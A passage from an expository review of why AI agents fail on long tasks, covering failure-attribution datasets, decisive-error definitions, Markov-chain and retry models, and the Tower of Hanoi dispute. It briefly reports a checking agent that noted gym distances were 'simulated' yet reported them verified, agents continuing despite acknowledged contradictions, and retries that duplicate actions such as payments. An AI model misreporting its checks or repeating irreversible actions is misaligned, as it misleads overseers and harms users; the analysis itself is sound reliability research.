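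Serval tested one family of small models, with instructions in French, and the counter is trivial. A broader test, *Staying on Task* (2026), also found that the decline depends on the operation. With about 128,000 tokens of material, a DeepSeek model was 96% accurate on arithmetic but 26% on transforming tables.

### How close these tasks are to agent work

These experiments show that accuracy can decline as tasks get longer, even when each step is easy and the plan is given. They are weaker evidence about why agents fail, because agents must also decide what to do. In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed agent runs, most errors began as wrong decisions or invented facts about the task, neither of which can occur in the running-sum experiment.

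Agents also leave arithmetic to programs. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a closer analogue, in which a small model calculated a cryptographic checksum through 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier results. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model only had to pass the right values from one call to the next. It succeeded on several inputs. When it failed, it had usually passed on a wrong value, which corrupted everything after it. This kind of failure resembles Serval's counter more than self-conditioning.

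Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in published failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general-assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled it. Typically, the agent repeated a failed search or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier reports. These estimates depend on the researchers' reading of annotated transcripts, and an agent that repeats a failed action may not know what else to try.

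The biggest difference from the running sum is that an agent's mistakes can change the world as well as its context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that researchers demonstrated self-conditioning on artificial histories with no environment behind them. In the running sum, replacing a wrong total with the right one removes the mistake. Deleting the renaming from the Alex Turner agent's history would have left the account renamed, and the agent would no longer have known why.

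An environment can also help an agent recover from errors, and the running sum does not measure the ability to recover. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) tested models on chains of checkable tasks and found that the ability to complete long chains was only partly correlated with the ability to recover. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered most often, but some smaller models recovered well despite completing only moderately long chains.

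## Failure-attribution datasets and the search for the decisive step

In the running-sum experiment, a program scored every step. Most agent tasks have no such program, so researchers read records of agents' runs and mark the step where each run went wrong. These labels are evidence about whether all steps are equally hard, as p^n assumes. If a few steps cause most failures, an agent's average accuracy per step poorly predicts its chance of finishing a longer task.

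### What makes an error decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by asking what would have happened without it. Take a failed run τ and replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one. Leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones. If the new run, τ_t, succeeds, the mistake at step t was decisive. When several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest:

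t* = the smallest t for which τ fails and τ_t succeeds

In the Alex Turner run, the decisive error is probably the agent's choice to rename its own account. The agent then waited for 81 turns. Correcting one of those turns might also have saved the run, because the agent could still have looked up the right person and written to him, but the renaming counts as decisive under the rule because it came first.

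Which step counts as decisive depends on how the later steps change after a correction. Zhang and colleagues write that these steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any failed run decisive, however trivial. Suppose an agent misspells a search term at step 5, fixes the spelling, and deletes the wrong file at step 20. If someone corrects step 5 and every later mistake, the run succeeds, so the harmless misspelling counts as decisive. The alternative is to correct one step and let the agent continue by itself, but the new run can then fail for a new reason, and a yes-or-no definition no longer works.

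### Who labelled what

| Source | Runs labelled | What the label marks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failed | The decisive error | Experts were unsure of 15–30% of their labels |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2,518 solved and failed | The first mistake | κ = 0.73 on which step |
| Fan and colleagues | 1,000 solved and failed | Every step | κ = 0.77 on each step |
| Wang and colleagues | 95 failed | Where the fault began | No human check |

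Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs by 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together to answer questions. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. They judged from the logs whether correcting a step would have saved the run, without rerunning the systems to check.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, labelled agent runs on software bugs, command-line tasks and bioinformatics questions, and released 1,423 of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They counted a step as a mistake if the agent's choice was wrong given what it knew then and led the task away from any path to a solution. Two people looked for the first such step in each run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77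 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. They cannot have applied the last condition strictly, because agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake.

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had five models attempt each of 200 tasks, and experts labelled all 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. The experts could see labels suggested by three language models. When other annotators relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, they matched the original labels on 84% of steps, while the two original annotators agreed with each other on 89%, so the suggestions probably had only a modest effect.

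Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu et al., 2025), as a classification of errors on short or synthetic benchmarks.

### Where first mistakes fall

In TRAVERSE, the median first mistake came at step 14 in software runs and step 7 in command-line runs, although the median faulty run was about the same length in both (23 and 24 steps). In Fan and colleagues' data, the position also depended on the task. Agents answering research questions often went wrong at step 1, by sending an invalid tool call or failing to find a workable way to search. In simulated customer service, they tended to go wrong later, by breaking a company policy or misunderstanding a new request.

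Wang and colleagues found the earliest faults, with a median origin 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs they took from Who&When, they put the origin before the step that human experts had called decisive, usually because an earlier plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

Even with a constant hazard, more first mistakes fall near the start of a run, because a run can make its first mistake only once. An early first mistake therefore does not show that the opening steps are riskier. If an agent with a constant hazard passes half its tasks, half of its first mistakes come in the first 42% of the run. For the median to fall at 18%, the agent would have to pass only about 2% of its tasks. But failed runs also continue after the mistake, as the Alex Turner agent did for 81 turns, which makes the mistake look earlier as a share of the run.

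An agent's first mistake is often of a different type from its later ones. Rahman and colleagues report that errors of reasoning and planning make up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, make up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A developer who counted every mistake would spend too much effort on invalid commands, many of which follow from an earlier wrong belief. These shares depend on a language model's classification, and two models agreed only moderately on the broad type of error (κ = 0.66).

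Later mistakes are also far from independent. In software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Some of this gap must come from pooling easy runs with hard ones.

### What agents notice

In 38.5% of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent never acknowledged its first mistake. Agents that did usually did so because the environment had returned an error message. Without an error message, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

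Noticing a mistake did not reliably lead to fixing it. In software runs, agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks. In command-line runs, they usually noticed but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the tests that come with software projects, which show an agent that something is wrong and confirm when it has fixed it. They call the comparison between domains directional because some samples are small, and the paper is a draft with placeholders for some results.

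Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of 95 failed runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to check the work noted that distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

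The sample includes only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents notice contradictions in general. Runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction and fixed the problem would often have succeeded and been excluded.

### How well models find the step

Researchers want models to find the decisive step, but models are not good at it. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Zhang and colleagues' best method found the labelled step 14.2% of the time. In the short runs by automatically assembled teams, GPT-4o did worse when it read the whole log at once than random guessing, which would be right 19% of the time. In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

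More recent models do better. Among the six that Rahman and colleagues tested, the best found the exact first mistake in 27% of faulty software runs, 32% of faulty command-line runs and 63% of the much shorter bioinformatics runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best results on software and command-line runs rose to 49% and 54%. Models were better at judging whether a run contained a mistake, but each tended either to raise false alarms or to miss faulty runs. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged were free of mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 32% of the faulty runs.

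Fan and colleagues report a higher figure, 65.8% for Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, but it is not comparable because they also count the model as correct when neither it nor the experts found any error in a run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that looks for evidence of each error and then classifies the error's state. The method found the critical step 34% of the time on average over seven datasets, compared with 26% when the same model received only the failed run and a question.

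Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, on their labels and had it choose among several complete runs of each task. The chosen runs succeeded 90.2% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 81.8% for single runs by Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of software bugs, the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. The labels therefore help predict which runs succeed, but these results do not show whether the labelled steps caused the failures.

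### Three hard steps in a hundred

Suppose a task has 100 necessary steps, and the agent gets 97 of them right 99.99% of the time and the other three right 70% of the time. If no mistake can be repaired, the chance of success is

0.9999^97 × 0.7^3 = 0.990 × 0.343 = 34%

The average accuracy per step is 99.1%, and 0.991^100 is 40%. The formula overestimates success, as Todinov's inequality implies it must, but only by six points.

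The error is much larger when the task grows. If the extra length consists of 100 more easy steps, the success rate stays at 34%, while the predicted rate is 0.991^200, or 16%. If the extra length also contains three more hard steps, the success rate falls to 12%. Longer tasks fail more often almost entirely because they contain more hard steps. The same algebra applies to the key tokens in the reply to LeCun. If hard steps appear at a steady rate, success again decays exponentially with length.

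| Change to the 100-step task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Make the 97 easy steps perfect | 34.3% |
| Halve the error rate on the three hard steps | 61% |
| Add 100 easy steps | 33.6% |
| Add 97 easy steps and three hard ones | 12% |

An agent's average accuracy per step would not show any of this. If developers halved the error rate on the three hard steps, the average would rise only from 99.1% to 99.5%, but the success rate would nearly double.

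It is less clear whether steps are hard in themselves. *Aegis* (2025) reports that a model could consistently perform an operation that it had failed during a run, and that it applied rules correctly when it saw them in isolation but less reliably when they appeared among other information. If a crowded context makes steps hard, easy steps can lower accuracy on the hard ones by adding to the context. For example, if the 100 extra easy steps lowered accuracy on each hard step from 70% to 60%, the success rate would fall from 34% to 21%.

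### Is failure concentrated at a few steps?

The labels show that many failed runs went wrong at one identifiable step. The p^n model also predicts this, because if every step is equally risky and no mistake can be repaired, the first mistake in a run is decisive. One decisive step per run is therefore no evidence that a few steps are harder than the rest.

If risk were concentrated in a few steps, different runs of the same task would often fail at the same step. Suppose the three hard steps in the example are the 10th, 50th and 90th. About 46% of failures would occur at the first of them, 32% at the second and 22% at the third, so two failed runs would share a failure step 36% of the time. If all 100 steps were equally risky and the success rate were still 34%, two failed runs would share a failure step only about 1% of the time.

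Fan and colleagues' data could support a version of this test because five models attempted each task. However, the paper reports the positions of first errors by task source, not by individual task, and the models could take different routes to the same answer. Zhao's finding that METR's runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome is consistent with concentration, but those data show only whether each run passed or failed.

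Solved runs provide a different check on p^n, because under the formula every failed run contains a mistake and no solved run does. The table divides Rahman and colleagues' runs by whether they were solved and whether they contain a mistake. The paper reports the number of solved runs with a mistake and failed runs without one, and the other two counts are estimated from its percentages.

| | No first mistake found | First mistake found |
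|---|---|---|
| Solved | about 805 | 343 |
| Failed | 588 | about 780 |

The two kinds of run that the formula rules out make up 37% of the total. The 343 solved runs are not a serious problem, since p can be redefined to count only unrepaired mistakes. The 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, are harder to explain. Rahman and colleagues think these failures build up gradually, through several weak decisions instead of one wrong one. The labellers may also have missed some mistakes. Either way, Who&When could not have revealed failures of this kind, because Zhang and colleagues' experts had to choose one step in every failed run.

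Fan and colleagues conclude that failure comes from an accumulation of local mistakes, because failed runs contain many more wrong steps than solved ones (63% against 12% on GAIA). But they count every later step that depends on an error as wrong, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The average failed GAIA run has about eight steps, so a single uncorrected mistake at step 4 could make five of the eight wrong, or about 63%. Their figures are therefore as consistent with one decisive error as with many small ones.

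They also found that the weakest model, Qwen3-4B, had a relatively high share of correct steps. It often gave up early on difficult tasks, so it had less time to make mistakes. A model can thus have high average accuracy per step because it attempts fewer hard steps.

Some failed runs have more than one sufficient cause. In 34 of 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure. If each of two faults is enough to make a run fail, correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure, so under a strict counterfactual definition the run has no decisive error. The experts still picked one step, and might reasonably have picked either.

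In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the agent that directed the others. In 25 of these, the scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the director in 21 of those 25 runs. The labelled agents may have made mistakes, and nobody knows whether the runs would have succeeded without the crash. But if the crash had still happened, correcting the labelled step would not have made the run succeed.

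Labelling only failed runs also makes it hard to tell which mistakes are dangerous. A mistake that appears in 30 of 100 failed runs is probably harmless if it also appears in 30 of 100 solved runs, but the failed runs alone would make it look like a major cause of failure. Fan and colleagues found that 4% to 14% of steps in solved runs were wrong, depending on the source of the tasks, so harmless or repaired mistakes are common enough to matter.

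### Rerunning from the suspected step

The most direct way to test whether an error was decisive is to correct it and let the agent continue from there. Because agents behave differently from run to run, one rerun proves little. In the example with three hard steps, suppose a run failed at the first. Correcting that step gives the agent about a 49% chance of success, since it still has to get through the other two. Restarting the agent just before the step without correcting it gives about a 34% chance, because the agent often gets the step right on a second try.

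The correction therefore raises the success rate from 34% to 49%. A researcher would need more than 150 reruns of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting this effect. Someone who saw one corrected rerun succeed could easily credit the correction with a success that a plain restart would also have produced. The test needs fewer reruns near the end of a task, because at the last hard step a plain restart succeeds about 70% of the time and a corrected one almost always does.

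When rerunning an agent from the middle of a task is impractical, researchers can compare many runs of the same task instead. *Capable but Unreliable* (Wilson Lee, 2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, compared repeated runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. With the model and task held fixed, a tool call that departed from the standard path was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would too. This is better evidence that one mistake leads to another than a comparison of easy and hard tasks, but the link may not be causal because Lee did not choose which runs left the path.

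Wang and colleagues judged, without rerunning anything, whether returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to rescue each failed run. They thought it would have rescued 35 of 95. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. If they are right, most of the 95 runs would need someone to change the plan or the instructions before a restart could help.

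## Markov chains fitted to agent trajectories, with recoverable errors

Agents sometimes recover from errors on their own, without being restarted. The multiplicative model doesn't allow for this, but a Markov chain does. The chain has a fixed set of states, and the chance of moving to each state at the next step depends only on the current state. Researchers have proposed several such chains for agents but have tested them mostly on simulated data.

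### A chain with three states

Suppose an agent is always in one of three states: on track, off track or failed. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability e = 0.01. An agent that is off track returns with probability r = 0.3, fails for good with probability f = 0.1, and otherwise stays off track. A run of n steps succeeds if the agent is on track at the end.

If a and b are the probabilities that the agent is on track and off track after some number of steps, then one step later they are

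a′ = 0.99a + 0.3b
b′ = 0.01a + 0.6b

After about ten steps, b settles at about 2.5% of a, and both are then multiplied by 0.99755 at each step. Success therefore decays exponentially, as under p^n, but its half-life is 282 steps instead of 69. If f is zero, success stops decaying.

| Steps | No recovery (p^n) | Recovery, with some fatal errors | Recovery, with no fatal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 97% |
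| 100 | 37% | 77% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 8% | 97% |
| Half-life | 69 steps | 282 steps | None |

The 97% in the last column is r/(e + r), the long-run share of steps the agent spends on track. The model has the same form as Miranda's for tokens, but uses different numbers.

A simple formula explains the longer half-life. Each spell off track ends in either a return or a failure, and the chance that it ends in failure is f/(r + f), or 25%. The agent goes off track about once in 100 steps, so

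hazard per step ≈ e × f / (r + f) = 0.0025

This gives a half-life of 277 steps, close to the exact figure. The formula slightly overstates the hazard because an agent that is already off track can't go off track again. Recovery multiplies the half-life by about 1 + r/f, which is four here. The chain therefore behaves like the multiplicative model with a quarter of the error rate.

Wang and colleagues work through a similar chain with invented numbers, in which an agent goes off track at 3% of steps and an off-track agent fails at 5% of steps. Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 25% per step raises the share of runs on track after 100 steps from about 5% to about 60%. They conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery, but the formula supports this only when recovery is rare to begin with. Doubling the recovery rate from 25% to 50% would cut the hazard by 45%, while halving the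 rate of mistakes would cut it by 50%.

In the hand-built chain, the hazard starts at zero, because an agent must go off track before it can fail, and climbs to about 0.25% per step within ten steps. It never falls, so recoverable errors alone do not explain the declining hazard that Hamilton fitted to METR's data. The chain also assumes that an agent that has got back on track is no more likely to err than one that never went off, which self-conditioning contradicts. If the error rate tripled to 3% after the first mistake, the length at which half of runs end on track would drop from about 275 steps to about 160, and the hazard would rise during the run.

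### Estimating a chain from trajectories

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le describe TraceToChain, a method for estimating such a chain from recorded runs. It has three stages:

- It converts each event in a trajectory, such as a tool call or a piece of reasoning, into a list of numbers. These can come from simple rules (which tool, whether it is a retry, which error code) or from a model that encodes text.
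- It groups similar events into clusters and treats each cluster as a state, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry". An algorithm picks the number of clusters that separates the events most cleanly.
- It counts how often each state follows each other state, and how often a run ends in success or failure from each state.

If state i occurs c_i times and state j follows it c_ij times, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

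(c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2)

where m is the number of states. The added 1 prevents a move that happens not to appear in the data from getting a probability of zero. This matters a great deal for reliable agents. With five states, a state that occurs 100 times and never leads directly to failure still gets a failure probability of 0.9%, almost four times the whole hazard of the hand-built chain. Estimating a long half-life therefore takes very many recorded steps.

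The fitted chain's states, such as "plan" and "tool call", describe what an agent is doing, whereas the hand-built chain's "on track" and "off track" describe whether its work is going well. An agent that plans from a false belief may therefore be in the same fitted state as one that plans from a true belief. In the Alex Turner run, 81 turns of waiting would probably all fall into one harmless-looking cluster. Tran-Truong and Le suggest hidden Markov models, which allow for states that aren't directly observed, as a later extension.

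### Success within a budget of steps

Once TraceToChain has the probabilities, it calculates the chance that the agent succeeds within d steps:

R(d) = e₀ᵀ (I − Q^d) (I − Q)⁻¹ R

Q is the table of transition probabilities between unfinished states, R lists the chance of succeeding directly from each state, I is the identity matrix, and e₀ picks out the starting state. The formula adds the chances of succeeding at each step from 1 to d. The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of steps a run spends in each state before it ends.

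If the agent in the hand-built chain finishes the task with probability 0.02 at each on-track step, and its chance of staying on track is reduced to 0.97, the average run spends 44.4 steps on track and 1.1 steps off track. Multiplying each step count by the exit probability for that state gives an eventual success rate of 89% (44.4 × 0.02) and a failure rate of 11% (1.1 × 0.1).

| Budget d | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | Unlimited |
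|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success within the budget | 18% | 60% | 79% | 88% | 89% |

R(d) rises with the budget d and can't fall, because a larger budget gives the agent more time to finish the same task. A survival curve falls with task length because longer tasks give the agent more chances to fail. Tran-Truong and Le nevertheless call R(d) a reliability decay curve, the name Khanal and colleagues gave to success plotted against task duration.

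A chain can describe success against task length if the chance of finishing depends on the task. If a task takes n on-track steps on average, the chance of finishing at each one is 1/n, and the eventual success rate is

1 / (1 + hn), with h = e × f / (r + f)

This is METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1, and its 50% horizon here is 400 steps. The same agent has an exponential curve on tasks with a fixed number of steps. The curves differ because when an agent can finish at any step, its runs vary widely in length, and mixing lengths flattens the curve just as mixing difficulties does. A log-logistic curve is therefore compatible with a nearly constant hazard within each run.

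An engineer can also use a fitted chain to predict the effect of a change before collecting new runs. Doubling r in the example, perhaps by adding a backup search tool, would raise eventual success from 89% to 93%. The prediction assumes the new tool changes nothing else about the agent's behaviour.

### Checks for memory, and the evidence so far

TraceToChain has two checks of whether a chain describes the data. The first compares the chain with a second-order version, in which the next state depends on the last two states instead of one. This comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, which works much like the Bayesian one Hamilton used. The second check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the lengths of successful runs with those the chain predicts. Users should reject the chain if it fails either check.

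Tran-Truong and Le tried the checks on simulated data. Both checks accepted all 30 sets of trajectories from ordinary chains. Of the 15 sets from second-order chains, the timing test rejected none and the criterion rejected all, so the timing of successes alone is a poor guide to whether agents have memory. Neither check tests directly for an effect that lasts many steps, such as a false belief the agent adopted at the start.

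The main test of the method uses seven sets of 400 synthetic trajectories, each set named after an agent design such as ReAct or AutoGPT. A program generated the trajectories from known Markov chains and added noise. Tran-Truong and Le fitted a chain to half of each set and predicted the success curve of the other half. The largest error at any budget was 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the seven sets' largest errors was 4.8. Chance alone could easily move a success rate measured on 200 runs by that much, so the predictions were accurate. Because the data came from Markov chains, the test shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain where one exists, but not that agents behave like chains.

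Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge this. They leave recorded runs on SWE-bench (software bugs) and τ-bench (simulated customer service) for later because the steps in those runs must first be described consistently. As an illustration, they calculate chains from published summaries of real agent failures, but the results are hard to reconcile. For an agent design called Reflexion, the exit probabilities in one table imply an eventual success rate between 55% and 82%, while another table gives 7%. The chains have six and twelve states. Either the choice of states greatly affects the result or the chains describe different data.

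The paper cites two earlier methods, TriCEGAR and ProbGuard, that learn Markov models from recorded runs. Its comparison lists them as related work on checking and monitoring agents, not as estimates of how success changes with length.

### Retries as a chain

A retry is a simple form of recovery, and Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models it with a chain whose steps are whole attempts. A task needs T tool calls, and an attempt succeeds only if all of them do. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails, its record stays in the agent's context and raises the error rate to ε₁ on every later attempt. The chance of success within K attempts is

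p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)], where p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T

Yang fitted this model to results that the vendor Verdent AI published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The agent fixed 76.1% of bugs in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have fixed 98.6%. In Yang's fit, later attempts have a success rate of 11.3%. Assuming eight calls per task, their error rate per call is 7.1 times as high as on the first attempt.

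The formula matches the data exactly because it has two free parameters and was fitted to two numbers. Differences between tasks also explain the same figures without any contamination. If the agent could never fix 18.8% of the bugs and fixed each of the others 93.7% of the time on each attempt, it would also score 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% in three.

In Yang's other examples, two agents that started afresh on each attempt also gained much less from retries than independence predicts, which suggests that differences between tasks explain much of the shortfall. USEagent's success rate rose from 33.2% in one attempt to 49.5% in five, when independence would give 86.7%, and OpenHands rose from 26.8% to 44.1% instead of 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to task difficulty, but doesn't consider the same explanation for Verdent. The estimate that clearing the context would solve 21% more tasks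 assumes that fresh attempts are independent, which the figures for USEagent and OpenHands contradict.

Yang also derives an ideal number of calls per attempt for a fixed total budget, but the result is wrong. With 100 calls in total and a 10% error rate per call, the derived ideal is ten attempts of ten calls, which gives a 98.6% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. By Yang's success formula, 100 attempts of one call each would almost never all fail. In practice, the number of calls an attempt needs depends on the task.

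*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models retries in which no failure ends the run. The system it describes writes software together with a mathematical proof that the software is correct. It has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants (statements that stay true throughout a loop), and passing an automatic solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the system retries the stage until it succeeds. A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the whole process takes 4/δ. At δ = 0.5, the process takes eight attempts on average and at most 17 in 99% of cases. With one attempt per stage, only 6% of runs would succeed.

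If every stage has a reliable check and unlimited retries, a task with twice as many stages takes twice as many attempts but succeeds just as often.

Dantas and colleagues simulated over 90,000 trials by drawing random numbers from the distributions in their own model, and they report that the results confirmed the formula. The averages had to match 4/δ, apart from chance, however language models behave. They leave tests with real models for later. One of their equations also gives the average as (4 − 3δ)/δ, which would be five attempts instead of eight at δ = 0.5, but their theorem and simulations use the correct value.

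The key assumption is that δ is above zero at every stage of every problem. If a model cannot find an invariant for some program, the loop never ends. A solver also checks the code only against a specification, so a system that writes its own specification can finish with a valid proof of the wrong property.

### Measured recovery rates

Calculating a half-life from the three-state chain requires knowing how often agents go off track and what share of those episodes end in failure. Each published measurement provides only part of this information.

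Rahman and colleagues' labels come closest to measuring the error rate e and the recovery rate r. In software runs, the error rate was 3% after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one, which corresponds to e = 0.03 and r = 0.6 and implies that 95% of steps are correct in the long run. But an agent can take a correct step while still relying on a false belief, so a correct step after an error doesn't always mean the agent has recovered.

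Their data also give a rough minimum for the recovery rate, because agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. If the labels match the chain's "off track" state, agents recovered from at least 30.5% of first spells off track. If they also recovered at least as often from later spells, recovery lengthened the half-life at least 1.4-fold. The true recovery rate could be higher because some agents recovered from the first mistake and failed because of a later one.

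Wang and colleagues also cite figures for an early coding agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, which eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its edits, but at only 57.2% after one had failed. Failure may have made the next attempt worse, or the edits that failed may have been harder from the start. In a separate experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, researchers deliberately introduced tool faults, and agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

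These last figures suggest that a chain needs at least two kinds of off-track state. If explicit and plausible errors are equally common, and an agent repairs every error it flags and no others, then 9% of the explicit errors and 41% of the plausible ones are fatal. The average is 25%, the same as in the hand-built chain. Repairing every explicit error would lengthen the half-life by only about a fifth, because most fatal errors come from plausible values.

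However, an agent may detect an error without repairing it. In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, agents responded to an error in 34, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but none of these responses fully removed it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so the same loop came back in a different form. Because the study covers only failed runs, it can't give a recovery rate, but it shows how an agent can appear to recover without doing so.

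Retrying can also do damage. In UndoBench, a benchmark Wang and colleagues cite, the confirmation of a completed action was lost, and agents that simply retried duplicated the action's effects in 53% of trials. If the action were a payment, the attempt to recover would cause harm by making the payment twice.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 are designed to measure recovery directly in agents that operate a computer. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) introduces CUA-Recovery, which has 2,250 faulty states from 619 failed runs of six agents. The agent being tested takes over 0 to 25 steps after the original mistake and is not told that anything is wrong. The benchmark records whether it notices the error, how much of the task it completes, and whether it finishes the task in any of three runs.

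The three-state chain assumes that an agent that has been off track for 25 steps is as likely to recover as one that has just made its mistake, and this design could test that assumption. If agents recover less often from older mistakes, one off-track state is not enough. The scores could not simply replace r in the formula. The starting states all come from runs in which an agent failed to recover, so they are harder than typical mistakes. But counting a success in any of three runs makes recovery look more likely, since a 30% chance per run gives a 66% chance of at least one success in three independent runs.

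*Lost in Recovery* (2026) tests recovery separately from the rest of the task. It disturbs a state from the middle of a run and checks whether replaying the run's remaining actions after the repair still gives the original result. Because those actions are fixed, the test isolates the repair. But an artificial disturbance may be easier to repair than a real error, because it need not come with the mistaken belief that would have caused the error.

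### From recovery to unlimited horizons

In a chain with no fatal errors, the agent always gets back on track eventually, so longer tasks do not reduce its success rate below r/(e + r), where e is the error rate and r is the recovery rate. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.3, that limit is about 97%, so the agent has no 50% time horizon. On this view, better recovery could remove the limit on task length even if agents make mistakes just as often.

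The argument holds only if f is exactly zero. If an off-track agent has even a 0.1% chance per step of failing for good, success decays exponentially again, with a half-life of a little over 20,000 steps. That horizon would be very long in practice, but finite. Agents take some actions that they can't undo, so f is unlikely to be zero.

Recovery also must not get harder as the run goes on. If old mistakes accumulate in the agent's context or files, e could rise or r could fall, and success would decline with length even without fatal errors. A fixed limit on time or cost would have the same effect, since longer tasks would be more likely to run out of budget.

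An agent with an unlimited 50% horizon can also have a very short horizon at higher reliability. The agent with e = 0.01 and r = 0.3 is on track 99% of the time after one step but only 98.3% after two, so its 99% horizon is a single step. For an unlimited 99% horizon, r would have to be at least 99 times e. A run fails only if it ends while the agent is off track, so an agent that could tell when it was off track and kept working until it recovered would always succeed. Dantas and colleagues' loop does this by stopping only when the solver accepts the proof. Voting among several samples can also catch an error before it takes effect, if most of the samples are right.

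## The million-step Tower of Hanoi run and threshold theorems

MAKER is a system that uses a small language model to complete very long tasks by holding a vote on every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it made 1,048,575 consecutive moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. A few months earlier, researchers at Apple had reported that reasoning models fail at the puzzle after one or two hundred moves.

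### Apple's result and the dispute over it

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to move the whole stack to the third peg. With N disks the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk doubles the length of the task while the rules stay the same.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves), but its accuracy started to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Including the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

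In eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A constant accuracy per move does not fit both this result and the 31-move puzzles, where Claude almost never failed. If half of all runs had gone wrong by move 40, the multiplicative model would predict only 58% success at 31 moves. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so its accuracy per move changed with puzzle size, but not in a consistent direction.

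Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the models' failures on the design of the test. A written solution takes about 10 tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot list the moves for more than 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid a very long answer. Lawsen also applied p^n to tokens, calculating that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would write a fully correct list of 10,000 tokens less than 37% of the time. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, compared the puzzles to trick questions that a tester can enlarge until the model runs out of tokens.

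Lawsen had Claude Opus write most of his reply, and according to The Decoder he later said he had meant it as a joke. The reply correctly objected that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. But token limits do not explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's arithmetic doesn't explain them either, because 99.99% accuracy per token would give 77% success over that length.

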